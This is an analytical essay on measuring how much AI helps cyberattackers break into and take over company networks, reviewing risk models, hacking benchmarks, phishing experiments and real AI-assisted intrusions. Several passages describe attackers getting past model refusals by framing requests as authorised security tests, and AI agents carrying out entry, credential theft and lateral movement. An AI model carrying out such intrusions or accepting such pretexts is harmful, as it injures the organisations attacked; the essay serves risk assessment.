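The test understates AI's help to attackers who cannot buy access only if AI also improves their chance of entry. If that chance stayed at 0.02, their overall chance of success would rise from 0.002 to 0.012, the same sixfold increase that the test shows. The test's 60% success rate would still be fifty times too high for them.

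Which measure matters more depends on how many attackers are in each group. If ten buyers and a thousand excluded attackers each make one attempt, AI raises the buyers' expected successes from one to six and the excluded attackers' from two to 180. With only ten excluded attackers, their expected successes would rise from 0.02 to 1.8, and the buyers would remain the larger problem. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who would attack a company if they could get in.

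Whether the attacker can try elsewhere also matters. Someone who couldn't buy access but would accept any victim would have a 63% chance of at least one success after attacking about 500 companies without AI, or five with it. An attacker with a fixed target can only try the same company again, and the defences that stopped the first attempt are probably still in place. The staff may also be on guard by then.

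The formula's value for "takeover given entry" may differ between attackers, so a figure from a test may not apply to all of them. A company that an amateur can enter through a neglected server has probably neglected its internal defences too, which would make takeover easier than in a well-built test. A carefully defended bank may be hard both to enter and to take over. The foothold also differs, since exploiting a flaw may give control of a single web server, while a test might supply an employee's account.

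### Quantitative models of AI-assisted attacks

Researchers have begun to quantify this kind of calculation. Murray and colleagues built nine models of different attacks. Most of the lead authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. The models break the chance of success into steps from MITRE's catalogue, so initial access can have its own estimate.

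The most detailed model covers professional criminal groups that use ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, the estimated chance of initial access is 60% (range 25% to 90%). The model counts an attempt only once the attackers have found a company with a vulnerable web application. Multiplying the probabilities of all the technical steps gives a 6.4% chance of success. Leaving out initial access raises this to about 10.7%, which is roughly what an assumed-breach version of the same attack would show.

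With the best AI of late 2025, the most likely estimate for initial access rises from 60% to 66%. With an AI that could solve every task in the two hacking benchmarks the researchers used, it rises to 77%. These gains are much smaller than the fifteenfold improvement in the example above, but an estimate that starts at 60% cannot even double. The estimates assume that the attacker has already finished searching, much as an assumed-breach test assumes that the attacker has already broken in.

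Help with the earlier work can still appear elsewhere in the model, in the estimates of how many groups attack and how often. The most likely number of groups making such attacks rises from 10 to about 12 with the AI of late 2025 and to about 18 with the stronger AI. The most likely number of attempts per group rises from 200 a year to about 215 and then 250. These estimates are among the least certain. The nine human experts who worked on this model disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The figures with AI come from a language model playing five imaginary experts, whose estimates for quantities were up to 70% lower than the humans'.

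The new attackers in the model are more groups of the same kind, with about ten members and resources of around $1 million, rather than amateurs. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble with people who don't attempt attacks today, because both the number of attackers and the number of attempts start at zero. The two-part formula has the same weakness. As the chance of entry without AI approaches zero, the relative uplift grows without limit, even if the chance with AI is still small. Any report of a ninetyfold improvement should therefore include the two probabilities used to calculate it.

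Another of the nine models is close to the assumed-breach case. A very small group buys credentials, steals data and threatens to publish it. The AI of late 2025 didn't improve this group's chance of success, but the model showed one of the largest increases in the number of attacks. A test that reports only success per attempt would miss that kind of help even though the attacker is a buyer. (All the AI estimates for this model come from the simulated experts, so it is weak evidence that AI doesn't help buyers succeed.)

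A third model represents a broker who steals credentials through phishing. It gives some detail on the break-in but only a rough estimate of what happens after the sale. Murray and colleagues suggest that future work could link it to the ransomware model. That would make it possible to compare AI's help to the seller with its help to the buyer.

In a discussion under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one reader objected to SaferAI's method of multiplying separate estimates, because the number of attacks may rise sharply once they become profitable, and defenders will spend more if their losses grow. SaferAI's side agreed that treating all the parameters as independent is a limitation, but said that modelling the connections would require still more estimates from experts. The objection applies equally to separate estimates for entry and takeover, because if AI made takeover nearly certain,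 people who had never bothered to look for a way in might start looking.

For some attacks, gaining access is almost the whole difficulty. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study malware that spreads by itself and destroys data. They identify the main bottleneck as an "elite exploit", which can take control of widely used software without any action by the user. The same exploit gets the worm into one machine after another, so its author doesn't need a broker. In April 2017 a group leaked such exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively.

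Halstead and Righetti asked experts and forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop such an exploit in three months. The respondents' direct estimates put the risk from worms at roughly three to five times its previous level. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so the multiple is very approximate. But an assumed-breach test would be the wrong way to check for this danger, since Kimi K3 once completed The Last Ones despite weak results in exploit writing.

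### Other ways in

Supporters of assumed breach can reply that few people have no way into a network. Infostealers have collected many logins, some of which circulate for little or no money. An attacker who can't find a broker may find one of these logins or guess a weak password, as KNP's attackers did.

Attackers who cannot buy access can also turn to public exploits. Murray and colleagues, citing British government research, note that criminals can usually find an exploit for a serious flaw within a week of the patch, and that 10% of devices may still lack the patch four months later. But many public exploits only demonstrate a flaw. Of the flaws published in 2023, more than 7,000 had demonstration code and only 206 had a dependable exploit ready for use in attacks. AI might turn demonstration code into a dependable exploit for an attacker who lacks the skill, and a test that starts inside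 the network would miss that help.

These routes suit attackers who will accept any victim better than attackers who want a particular one. Suppose that one company in ten uses a product with a newly discovered flaw, and one in ten of those has failed to patch it. An attacker who scans 10,000 companies will find about 100 to attack, but the chance that a particular company is vulnerable is only 1%. Similarly, thousands of leaked passwords may be available, but none for the company the attacker wants.

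Insiders are the exception. A dishonest employee has a foothold in only one company, but if they have a grudge, it may be the company they want to attack. Some assumed-breach tests already simulate such an insider, and an outsider who bribes an employee could end up in much the same position.

The way criminals use AI also seems to support starting inside, but it is weak evidence of how many attackers remain outside. Anthropic found that, in under a year, medium- and high-risk users grew from 33% to 56% of the people misusing its models for hacking. Much of the growth came from activities that normally follow entry, such as moving between machines and stealing credentials from them, so many of these people had evidently found a way in. People who never get in would be largely missing from this evidence, because they have no reason to ask for help with lateral movement.

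Testers can also answer that they measure entry separately, for instance by asking a model to find or exploit flaws in software. This is sensible, and a low score on one test needn't distort the other, but the results are hard to combine. The 0.02 and 0.3 in the example are chances of getting into a company. A model that exploits half the flaws in a benchmark doesn't have a 50% chance of doing that, because it first has to find a flaw in something the company uses, and the exploit has to work on the company's own version. To estimate the chances of an attacker who can't buy access, a tester needs the rates of entry and takeover for the same sort of company, with the takeover attempt starting from the foothold gained at entry.

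## Tests of whether AI can get in without being given a foothold

In a few tests published in 2026, the AI has to break in before it can do anything else. Two cover both entry and takeover: the Cyber Weapon Index, from the American consulting firm Booz Allen, and AgentCyberRange, from Fudan University in Shanghai. Their results seem to conflict on which stage is harder. Other studies look at a single way in, such as exploiting a software flaw or tricking an employee by email.

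### The Cyber Weapon Index

For the first edition of the index, in September 2026, Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models against a Windows network managed with Active Directory. Each model worked by itself, issuing one command at a time. In some runs it had an employee's stolen login, and in others it had to get in from outside without one. Booz Allen repeated the runs but does not say how many times.

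The index ranks models by the average of two scores. The attack score measures how far a model got through the stages of an intrusion, up to control of the domain, and combines results from both kinds of run. Booz Allen based it on network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, because a model's own reports of success can be false. The other score measures how well a model finds flaws in software without seeing the source code.

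On this network, getting in was clearly easier than taking over the domain. About two-thirds of the models reliably got in without a login, but only Anthropic's Claude Mythos then took over the domain. With the stolen login, Mythos took over the domain in every attempt. Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2 also reached the final stage, and must have used the login, since only Mythos got that far without it.

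Other models soon joined Mythos. Booz Allen's October 2026 update covers 30 models and puts three in its top category. It reports that Claude Opus 5 took full control in every attempt, whether or not it was given the login. The highest attack score for a Chinese model rose from 47 to 70, compared with 86 for the top American model. The Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, runs on a user's own computer, where no AI company can monitor it.

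It is hard to apply the two-thirds figure to other companies, because Booz Allen does not describe the way in. It could have been a well-known flaw, a weak password or something subtler. The flaw-finding test offers a hint. Only Anthropic's best models spotted a genuine, previously unknown flaw in a large software library, and only Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. Since most of the models got into the network anyway, the way in presumably didn't depend on a discovery that difficult. (Booz Allen also writes that all nine frontier models it tried scored zero on the genuine flaw, an inconsistency noted in The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.)

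The ranking also depends on testing each model alone. By itself, Sonnet 5 came 15th, with 13 points to Mythos's 80. Claude Sonnet performed about as well as Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness, software that supplies a model with tools, memory and feedback. The Next Web describes this as closing a gap of 67 points, but Booz Allen publishes no score for Sonnet with the harness. More than half of the gap comes from the flaw-finding score, which the harness may not have changed.

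Booz Allen found that most models stalled shortly before full takeover, and that fairly simple supporting software could get weaker models past that point. Criminals would have good reason to use such software, so the results for models alone probably understate what an attacker could do after getting in. The findings show much less about whether the software would help when getting in is harder.

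Booz Allen calls the network "defended" but does not say whether anyone tried to remove the intruder. It reports that its own countermeasures, such as deceiving the attacking AI, cut attackers' success by more than 95%, but gives no details of that test. Alongside the index, the firm released Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting AI attacks, so it benefits if readers find the attacks alarming and the countermeasures impressive. That makes the missing details about the entry point and the defences more of a problem.

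### AgentCyberRange

The second test, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), is much better documented. It covered six models, each working through a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code. In the web exploitation part, the AI receives the address of a real web application, such as the blogging software WordPress, and looks for as many flaws as it can. The 15 applications contain 110 flaws that count towards the score. Of these, 56 were already public, 18 were previously undisclosed and the researchers added 36.

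In the other part, called post-exploitation, the AI attacks eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Despite the name, the AI also starts outside the networks in this part. It receives only the addresses of the machines it can reach directly, and has to break into one of them before it can attack those behind it. Most of the machines are decoys or supporting services, and only 43 are on the intended routes.

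The best system, GPT-5.5 with Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks on average. If a task counts as solved when any of three attempts succeeded, the figures rise to 28.2% and 43.9%.

Most failures in the web part came from not exploring far enough to find the page with the flaw. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two clicks or other actions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. When the researchers told it which pages had flaws, its average success rate doubled to 32.1%. Naming the type of flaw as well raised it only to 33.0%.

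Inside the networks, a map hardly helped GPT-5.5, but a list of specific weaknesses raised its success rate to 46.3%. The models wasted time on machines with no useful weakness and failed to look for passwords on those they had taken over. In one network, every model missed a route from a company wiki through stored logins to a source code library, as did PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for security testing.

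Some of the networks had antivirus software or a simulated defender. The models could rewrite malicious files after antivirus software removed them, but they repeatedly set off decoys and left warnings in the logs. A model might therefore get into a real company's network but lose its foothold soon afterwards.

### Why the two tests disagree

In the Cyber Weapon Index, entry looks easy and takeover hard. AgentCyberRange seems to show the opposite, because its web score is half its post-exploitation score. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the two tests count.

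| | Cyber Weapon Index, without a login | AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 with Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of entry | Getting into the network | Each flaw found, out of 110 |
| Result | About two-thirds of models, reliably | 16.1% on average |
| Measure of what follows | Control of the domain | Each machine taken, including the first |
| Result | One model of 18 | 31.7% on average |

An intruder needs only one way in. Over three attempts, GPT-5.5 found at least one flaw in 12 of the 15 web applications, or 80%, although it found only 31 of the 110 flaws. The 80% figure is closer to what Booz Allen measured, but it overstates how often the model could get in, because many of the flaws, such as those that only let one user see another's data, would not give an attacker a foothold.

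The post-exploitation score gives credit for partial progress. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 41 machines, of which GPT-5.5 compromised 13 on average. If each network has one vulnerable entry machine, an AI that compromised all eight entry machines and went no further would score 19.5% without taking over any network.

Liu and colleagues report that the best models took over nearly every machine in some networks and got no further than the entry point in others. If AgentCyberRange counted only complete takeovers, its results would probably support Booz Allen's conclusion that takeover was the harder stage for the models of mid-2026. But an estimate for an excluded attacker needs both the probability of entry and the probability of takeover after entry, and the totals don't provide these because they don't separate the first machine from the rest.

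Other differences matter less. AgentCyberRange allowed 150 steps for each web application and 500 for each network, and it has no Windows domains. The choice of models probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro was tested in both and its results show the same pattern. In AgentCyberRange, it found 8.2% of the web flaws and solved 12.2% of the post-exploitation tasks. In Booz Allen's test, it got in and moved between machines but never took over the domain.

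Neither test gives the chance of getting into an ordinary company, because both use targets that the testers knew had a way in. The web applications in AgentCyberRange have more than seven known flaws each on average. If an AI can find a usable flaw in 80% of such applications, but only one company in ten exposes one, it would get into 8% of companies. (The one in ten is invented.)

### Exploits for known and new flaws

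AI has improved very quickly at turning a software flaw into a working attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it. The test checks 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's code.

In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview got as far as running its own code for 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 ever did so, for one flaw, and only when using OpenAI's command-line software. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

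Models earn points for partial progress here, so a perfect score means more than a middling one. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever running its own code. However, GPT-6 Astra may have seen some of the flaws, or discussions of them, in its training data.

OpenAI had the same concern, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack, which memorised answers can't explain.

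ExploitBench represents an attacker who reads a newly released patch, works out what it fixes and attacks people who haven't installed it. But browsers normally update themselves, and the attacker also has to get an employee to open a malicious page. Even then, an attack on V8 alone usually leaves the attacker inside the browser's sandbox.

OpenAI's expert-led assessments came closer to a real foothold. GPT-6 Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In a separate exercise, it combined several operating system flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. Together, these abilities could in principle give an attacker control of an employee's machine. OpenAI does not say how much the experts helped, and the results come from a less restricted version than most customers get.

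Few criminals need anything so advanced. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) argues that opportunistic attackers still do well with flaws that have been public for years, and won't do extra work unless they have to. Many of those flaws are in firewalls, VPN gateways and other devices at the edge of a company's network. ExploitBench doesn't cover these devices. Being able to attack a well-protected browser would matter more to someone who needs to get into a specific, well-run company.

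### Emails that employees click on

Phishing doesn't require a flaw in the company's software. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university, as part of its security training, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, the largest of the recent experiments on personalised phishing. An AI searched the web for each person's address, wrote a short profile, chose a plausible sender and composed a message.

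| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

AI personalisation more than doubled the click rate, at a cost of about three cents an email. The AI could personalise emails only for people with some public information online, a little over half of the staff. The human writer did much better, but was a senior researcher with expertise in phishing and spent seven minutes on each email. Only 99 of the human-written emails arrived, so their 24.2% click rate is a rough figure, though still clearly higher than the AI's.

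*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found no such gap. Among 101 participants split into groups, 54% of those sent personalised emails by AI clicked, as did 54% of those sent emails by human experts, 56% of those sent emails by AI with human help, and 12% of a control group. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference between 54% and 56% amounts to less than one person.

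The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models they could run privately, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small trial. The staff in their study also knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful. Click rates ranged from 10% to 54% for the same general method, so neither study provides a figure for companies in general.

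A click isn't entry, in any case. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that clicking a link often isn't enough to compromise a computer, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. The university experiment ended at the click. Nobody had to type a password or approve a login, and the emails came from a server that the spam filter had instructions to let through. (The filter might not have helped much. When the researchers exposed it to 3,949 of the emails, it flagged one.)

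How much the AI adds depends on what happens after the click. Suppose an attacker emails all 150 employees of a company, and 4% click on a generic message or 10% on a personalised one. At least one click is almost certain either way, so personalisation would add next to nothing if every click gave the attacker a foothold. If only one click in ten did, the chance of getting in would rise from about 45% to 78%. If it were one in fifty, the chance would rise from about 11% to 26%. (This treats the employees as independent and assumes that the AI can find something about all of them.)

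So AI may help most against companies that make a stolen password hard to use, such as those that require a second proof of identity, although the attacker's overall chance is lower there. It would also help an attacker who writes poorly or doesn't know the language. A skilled writer targeting one company would gain less, since they could write 150 personalised emails by hand in about 17 hours, and those emails might well work better.

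Researchers have good reasons to stop before entry. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured how suspicious people found AI-written emails instead of testing the emails on their intended targets, which would raise serious ethical concerns. An experiment that continued to entry would have to collect employees' passwords. These studies also cover only email, while many attackers now phone their victims.

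### Novices with chatbots, then with agents

These tests do not show how much an unskilled person could do with AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which RAND recruited 157 people and randomly gave half of them AI tools. The participants, who included novices and people with technical backgrounds, attempted three series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

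AI made little measurable difference to whether people finished. Almost nobody completed the two harder series, with or without AI. On the easiest series, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but most of the study's estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. A study of this size could have missed a real effect, especially as novices gained most on the first questions, where AI seems to have helped them get started.

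The safeguards also hindered participants with AI. Half of them had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of that half had to follow up three or more times.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models publicly available in April 2026. It solved every one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total, whereas the people in the earlier trial had been given eight hours. The instructions required no real knowledge of hacking, and the human mainly stepped in when a program got stuck.

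The two studies are consistent because the first measured what people could do when they had to understand and carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, while in the second the agent did the work. RAND did not run a new trial with novices, but in the old one, people without AI almost always failed the harder challenges. The uplift on those challenges must therefore be close to 100 percentage points for anyone who can install the agent and get it to cooperate.

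RAND concludes that novices will probably be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. That would matter most to people who have no broker and couldn't previously use a public exploit. But the challenges were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver looks for a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. No one was defending the systems, and the agent knew where to start. A novice trying to get into a real company would first have to find a system worth attacking, which the challenges did not test.

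## How attackers who use AI have actually got in

RAND's agent solved puzzles that nobody was defending, but criminals and spies have now used AI against real organisations. Investigators have published enough about a few of these attacks for us to examine how the attacker got in, whether AI did that part, and what AI did afterwards.

### The INC and Gentlemen servers

INC and The Gentlemen are ransomware groups that work through affiliates. In *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026), the security firm SOCRadar used seven exposed servers to reconstruct an operation that affiliates of both groups ran with AI. The servers held AI chats, stolen credentials and 46 builds of file-encrypting software, as Ahmed reports in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026).

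The 8,257 messages came from 133 sessions, an average of about 62 each, so the affiliates were doing long stretches of work with the AI. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that a person wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step. The AI carried out the steps through OpenCode, a coding agent, using commercial models that the operator reached through the OpenRouter service. When a model refused, the operator reworded the request to present it as an authorised security test.

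The affiliates got in by exploiting flaws in internet-facing systems, including VPN gateways, remote-support software and a web hosting control panel. Seven catalogued flaws appear in their records. They were actively exploiting three and had prepared to exploit a fourth, which has no confirmed victims. They had developed attacks on the other three flaws, or at least referred to those flaws.

AI probably did a good part of the breaking in, since the intrusions ran through the agent. But a person picked the victim and approved each step, and ordinary scanning software that doesn't use AI can find devices with a known flaw.

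Once inside, the intruders mapped the domain, tried to become domain administrators, collected passwords and copied files from finance, personnel, legal and executive folders. At one victim, a single reused password opened the VPN, the servers, the backups and the security management system. A test with well-chosen passwords would be harder than that. But many tests leave out the endpoint protection that large companies use, and the operators' own logs show mixed results against it.

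The attackers' starting positions must have varied. Someone who takes over a VPN gateway starts roughly where the models in Zero Energy began, on the network but without an account. Someone who hijacks a remote-support server may already control many of the company's computers through it.

The affiliates also used AI to keep records of victims, stolen credentials and progress. This helps an attacker who holds dozens of footholds at once, but a test on a single network doesn't measure that benefit.

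The Hacker News gives an estimate of 62 targeted organisations. Because this counts only targets, it can't be turned into a success rate, and it doesn't show that the affiliates needed AI to work on this scale. IntelFusions' *Ransomware affiliate robbed victims and his own gang too* (2026) reports that another Gentlemen affiliate, who calls himself Azazel, broke into more than two dozen organisations in six countries. He used stolen tokens and passwords, of the kind that software teams use to deploy code, to get into every confirmed victim except one, an AI company. His toolkit was built around open-source programs for finding such credentials. One token, from a company that provides online software, opened more than 150 databases.

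### The 3AM attack on schools

The 3AM case is closer to an assumed breach. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a school in the UK, then reached other schools on the same estate. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, published by the security firm Bitdefender in November 2026, Baciu argues that a person and an AI shared the work. The AI seems to have run as an agentic loop, a program that feeds each command's result to a model and runs whatever the model writes next.

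Much of the evidence comes from the timing. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, altered one part of it 49 seconds after that, and then rewrote it completely for a different Windows tool 47 seconds later. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small correction. Across nine retries, the gap stayed between 40 and 101 seconds regardless of how much of the command had changed, while moving to a new task took minutes. Baciu infers that a person may have been choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries.

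Other signs make it less likely that the attacker was a person using ready-made commands, who might leave similar gaps. The attacker tried to reach the schools' backup software through the wrong port and with a login method that didn't match the manufacturer's documentation. This is a typical error for a model writing from memory, and tested scripts wouldn't contain it. The attacker also left numbered revisions of the same script and neatly labeled output.

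The AI may have been most useful for connecting the schools. Each had its own domain, and the attacker set up trusts, which let accounts from one domain log in to another. Trusts are fiddly to configure because one wrong detail on either side stops them working. Baciu thinks this work suits a model that reads an error and tries again, but calls this an interpretation, not a finding. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's own machine and couldn't identify the model or rule out that a person was pasting commands back and forth by hand.

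All these signs come from work inside the schools' networks. They don't reveal whether AI helped with the first break-in, or whether the affiliate exploited a flaw, stole a password or paid a broker. An assumed-breach test would represent this attack rather well whichever it was, provided the test had several domains and someone watching. (A new trust between domains is rare, so defenders can set an alert for it cheaply.)

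### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Some of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002.

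In at least one case here, AI did carry out the entry. MITRE records that the group used Claude Code to attack a flaw in a public-facing system with code tailored to that target. The flaw let an outsider make the victim's web server send requests to internal systems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that Claude then found internal databases and administration pages, collected keys and access tokens, used them to move through the victim's cloud systems, and packed up tens of thousands of records for removal.

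The agent ran on a Kali Linux machine, the same kind that testers give their models. But the spies' machine was outside the victim's network, so the AI had to get in.

*Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that Claude did 80 to 90% of the operation independently. That figure presumably measures the amount of work, not its difficulty. People still set the strategy and built the software around the model. They also persuaded Claude that it was doing a defensive test for a security firm, and they directed the final download of the data.

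Of these cases, the campaign comes closest to an attacker with chosen targets using AI from the first step. But we can't tell from its result whether the failed attempts failed at entry or at takeover. If three of the 30 attempts succeeded (an invented figure), Claude might have got into only three networks and taken over all of them, or got into all 30 and taken over only three. An assumed-breach test of the same AI on the same networks would give a success rate of up to 100% in the first situation and 10% in the second.

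### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's November 2026 report on Binance's own investigation, the hackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

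In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft is poor evidence of what AI can do for an attacker, but better evidence of the risk of giving AI tools privileged access. An intruder can use an AI tool with access to internal systems much like an employee's account with the same access. Hacking tests that measure the attacker's model would not detect that risk.

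These thieves also differed from an affiliate who pays $439 for a login at whichever company is available, because they spent months preparing. They wanted one exceptionally rich victim, and the $6.3 billion at stake justified the wait.

In July 2026, AI broke into a real network at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no criminal buyer involved.

### Bought, stolen, exploited or unknown

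| Case | Way in | Did AI do it? | What AI did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| INC and Gentlemen affiliates | Exploited | Probably much of it, with a person approving | Carried out the steps inside and kept the records |
| 3AM | Unknown | Unknown | Probably retried failed commands and linked the schools' domains |
| Espionage campaign | Exploited | Yes, at one or more targets | Searched, stole credentials, moved between systems and packed up data |
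| Binance | Unknown, after months of deception | No sign of it | Binance's own AI tool was hijacked by the thieves |

*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, summarises another attack, carried out in February 2026 by a low-skilled person using several commercial AI services. The attacker got into weakly protected devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents.

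None of these four attackers is known to have bought access. This is only weak evidence against the argument that starting a test inside the network is realistic because criminals buy their way in, since four cases is a tiny sample. Of Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, 30% began with a foothold that another group had established. If the same share applied to attackers who use AI, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none of four cases began that way. Nobody can rule out a purchase in two of the four cases, because a bought password looks the same as one the attacker stole.

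The spies used AI to get in, and the INC and Gentlemen affiliates probably did too. These cases do count against a stronger claim, that attackers need AI only once they are inside.

### Which stages Anthropic's misusers wanted help with

Four cases are too few to show what is typical. Guru and colleagues used MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods to sort 13,873 observations of malicious activity. The observations came from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026.

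Most of the 832 account holders wanted help preparing for an attack: 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and nearly 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) sought help with lateral movement, which accounted for about 97 (0.7%) of the observations. Gaining higher privileges accounted for another 2.4%. Criminals therefore seldom turned to Claude that year for the skills that The Last Ones and Zero Energy test.

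One possible reason is that many of these people never got into a network, or were writing malware for others to use. Some may have got in and managed without AI. The data also end in March 2026, a month before any model finished The Last Ones, and an attacker has little reason to hand a takeover to a model that will fail halfway. The share could be much higher now.

The 54 people who sought help with lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 overall. Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement distinguished the riskiest accounts better than any other technique. The comparison is a little circular, because up to 30 of the 100 points are for actual or potential harm, and someone moving through a live network can do more harm. Still, the result supports testing takeover even if few criminals currently ask for help with it.

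Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for initial access in Verizon's 2026 breach report, which drew on Anthropic's data, according to theCUBE Research. TechTarget reports that fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. Criminals mostly used AI to do familiar things faster or more often. This could help someone shut out of the access market as much as a new exploit would, because most companies are breached through familiar methods.

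Anthropic sees a shift over the year in how attackers use AI, from gaining entry to working inside networks. From the first half of the year to the second, their use of AI for phishing fell 8.6%, while their use of it to discover accounts in networks they had already entered rose 8.9%. These changes are modest, and they could also come from better detection of some activities than others, or from phishers moving to models that nobody monitors, since a fairly small model can write a convincing email.

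The figures count techniques, not break-ins, so a person who asks for three pieces of malware and never uses them can add as much to the total as one who breaks into a hospital. Anthropic also chose these 832 accounts, out of all those it banned, because it had enough detail to classify what they did, so someone who asked a single harmless-looking question about a VPN product would probably not be among them.

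### What investigators can see

Every case here came to light because the attacker left evidence or was being watched. The INC and Gentlemen affiliates and Azazel exposed their servers. GTG-1002 used a model whose developer could read the requests. The 3AM affiliate left traces of oddly regular retries on the victims' machines, and a $6.3 billion theft was too large to go unnoticed. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer, leaves little evidence and steals a moderate amount may not appear in any report on AI.

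Which stages of an attack seem to involve AI also depends on what the investigator can see. A developer such as Anthropic can see its model at work from the search for victims to the theft of data, but it cannot see what the attacker does with other tools and may not know that a login came from a broker. Bitdefender could see commands arriving on school computers, so its evidence of AI begins after entry. If an AI had found the way in from the attacker's own machine, it would have left little on the school computers to identify it.

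Outsiders could read the attackers' exchanges with the model in only two of the espionage and ransomware cases, and those are the two in which AI seems to have broken in. They couldn't read them in the 3AM case, so AI's role in entry there is unknown. The difference between the cases therefore isn't evidence about how spies and ransomware crews work.

Detailed reports of failed attempts to enter well-run companies are even scarcer, so published cases can't provide the chance of entry that a threat model needs. They can show that something is possible, and the espionage campaign showed in 2025 that AI-run entry was possible with models far weaker than today's.

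### The 84% figure

Surveys of victims don't depend on an attacker's carelessness. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) publicised one that seemed to show how common AI had become. The survey, Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), reports that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". Semperis sells protection for Active Directory and similar systems.

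The 84% is a share of victim organisations, not of attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* that the survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. Of these organisations, 69% had suffered several within a year. A firm hit four times, once with AI, could count towards the 84%.

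The link between AI and an attack can also be very loose. Semperis reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack and that 44% said attackers had exploited their own AI agents or systems. These add up to exactly 84%, the headline figure, which suggests that it combines them. If so, more than half of that figure consists of cases like Binance, in which the AI belonged to the victim and the attackers may not have used any.

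Even the 40% figure depends on victims knowing whether their attackers used AI. Bitdefender's analysts had the commands from the 3AM attack, timed to the second, and still couldn't tell which model was involved or whether a person was pasting its output. An IT manager who answers a questionnaire months after an attack will usually have less evidence. Some may have assumed AI was involved because of a well-written phishing email or a news story.

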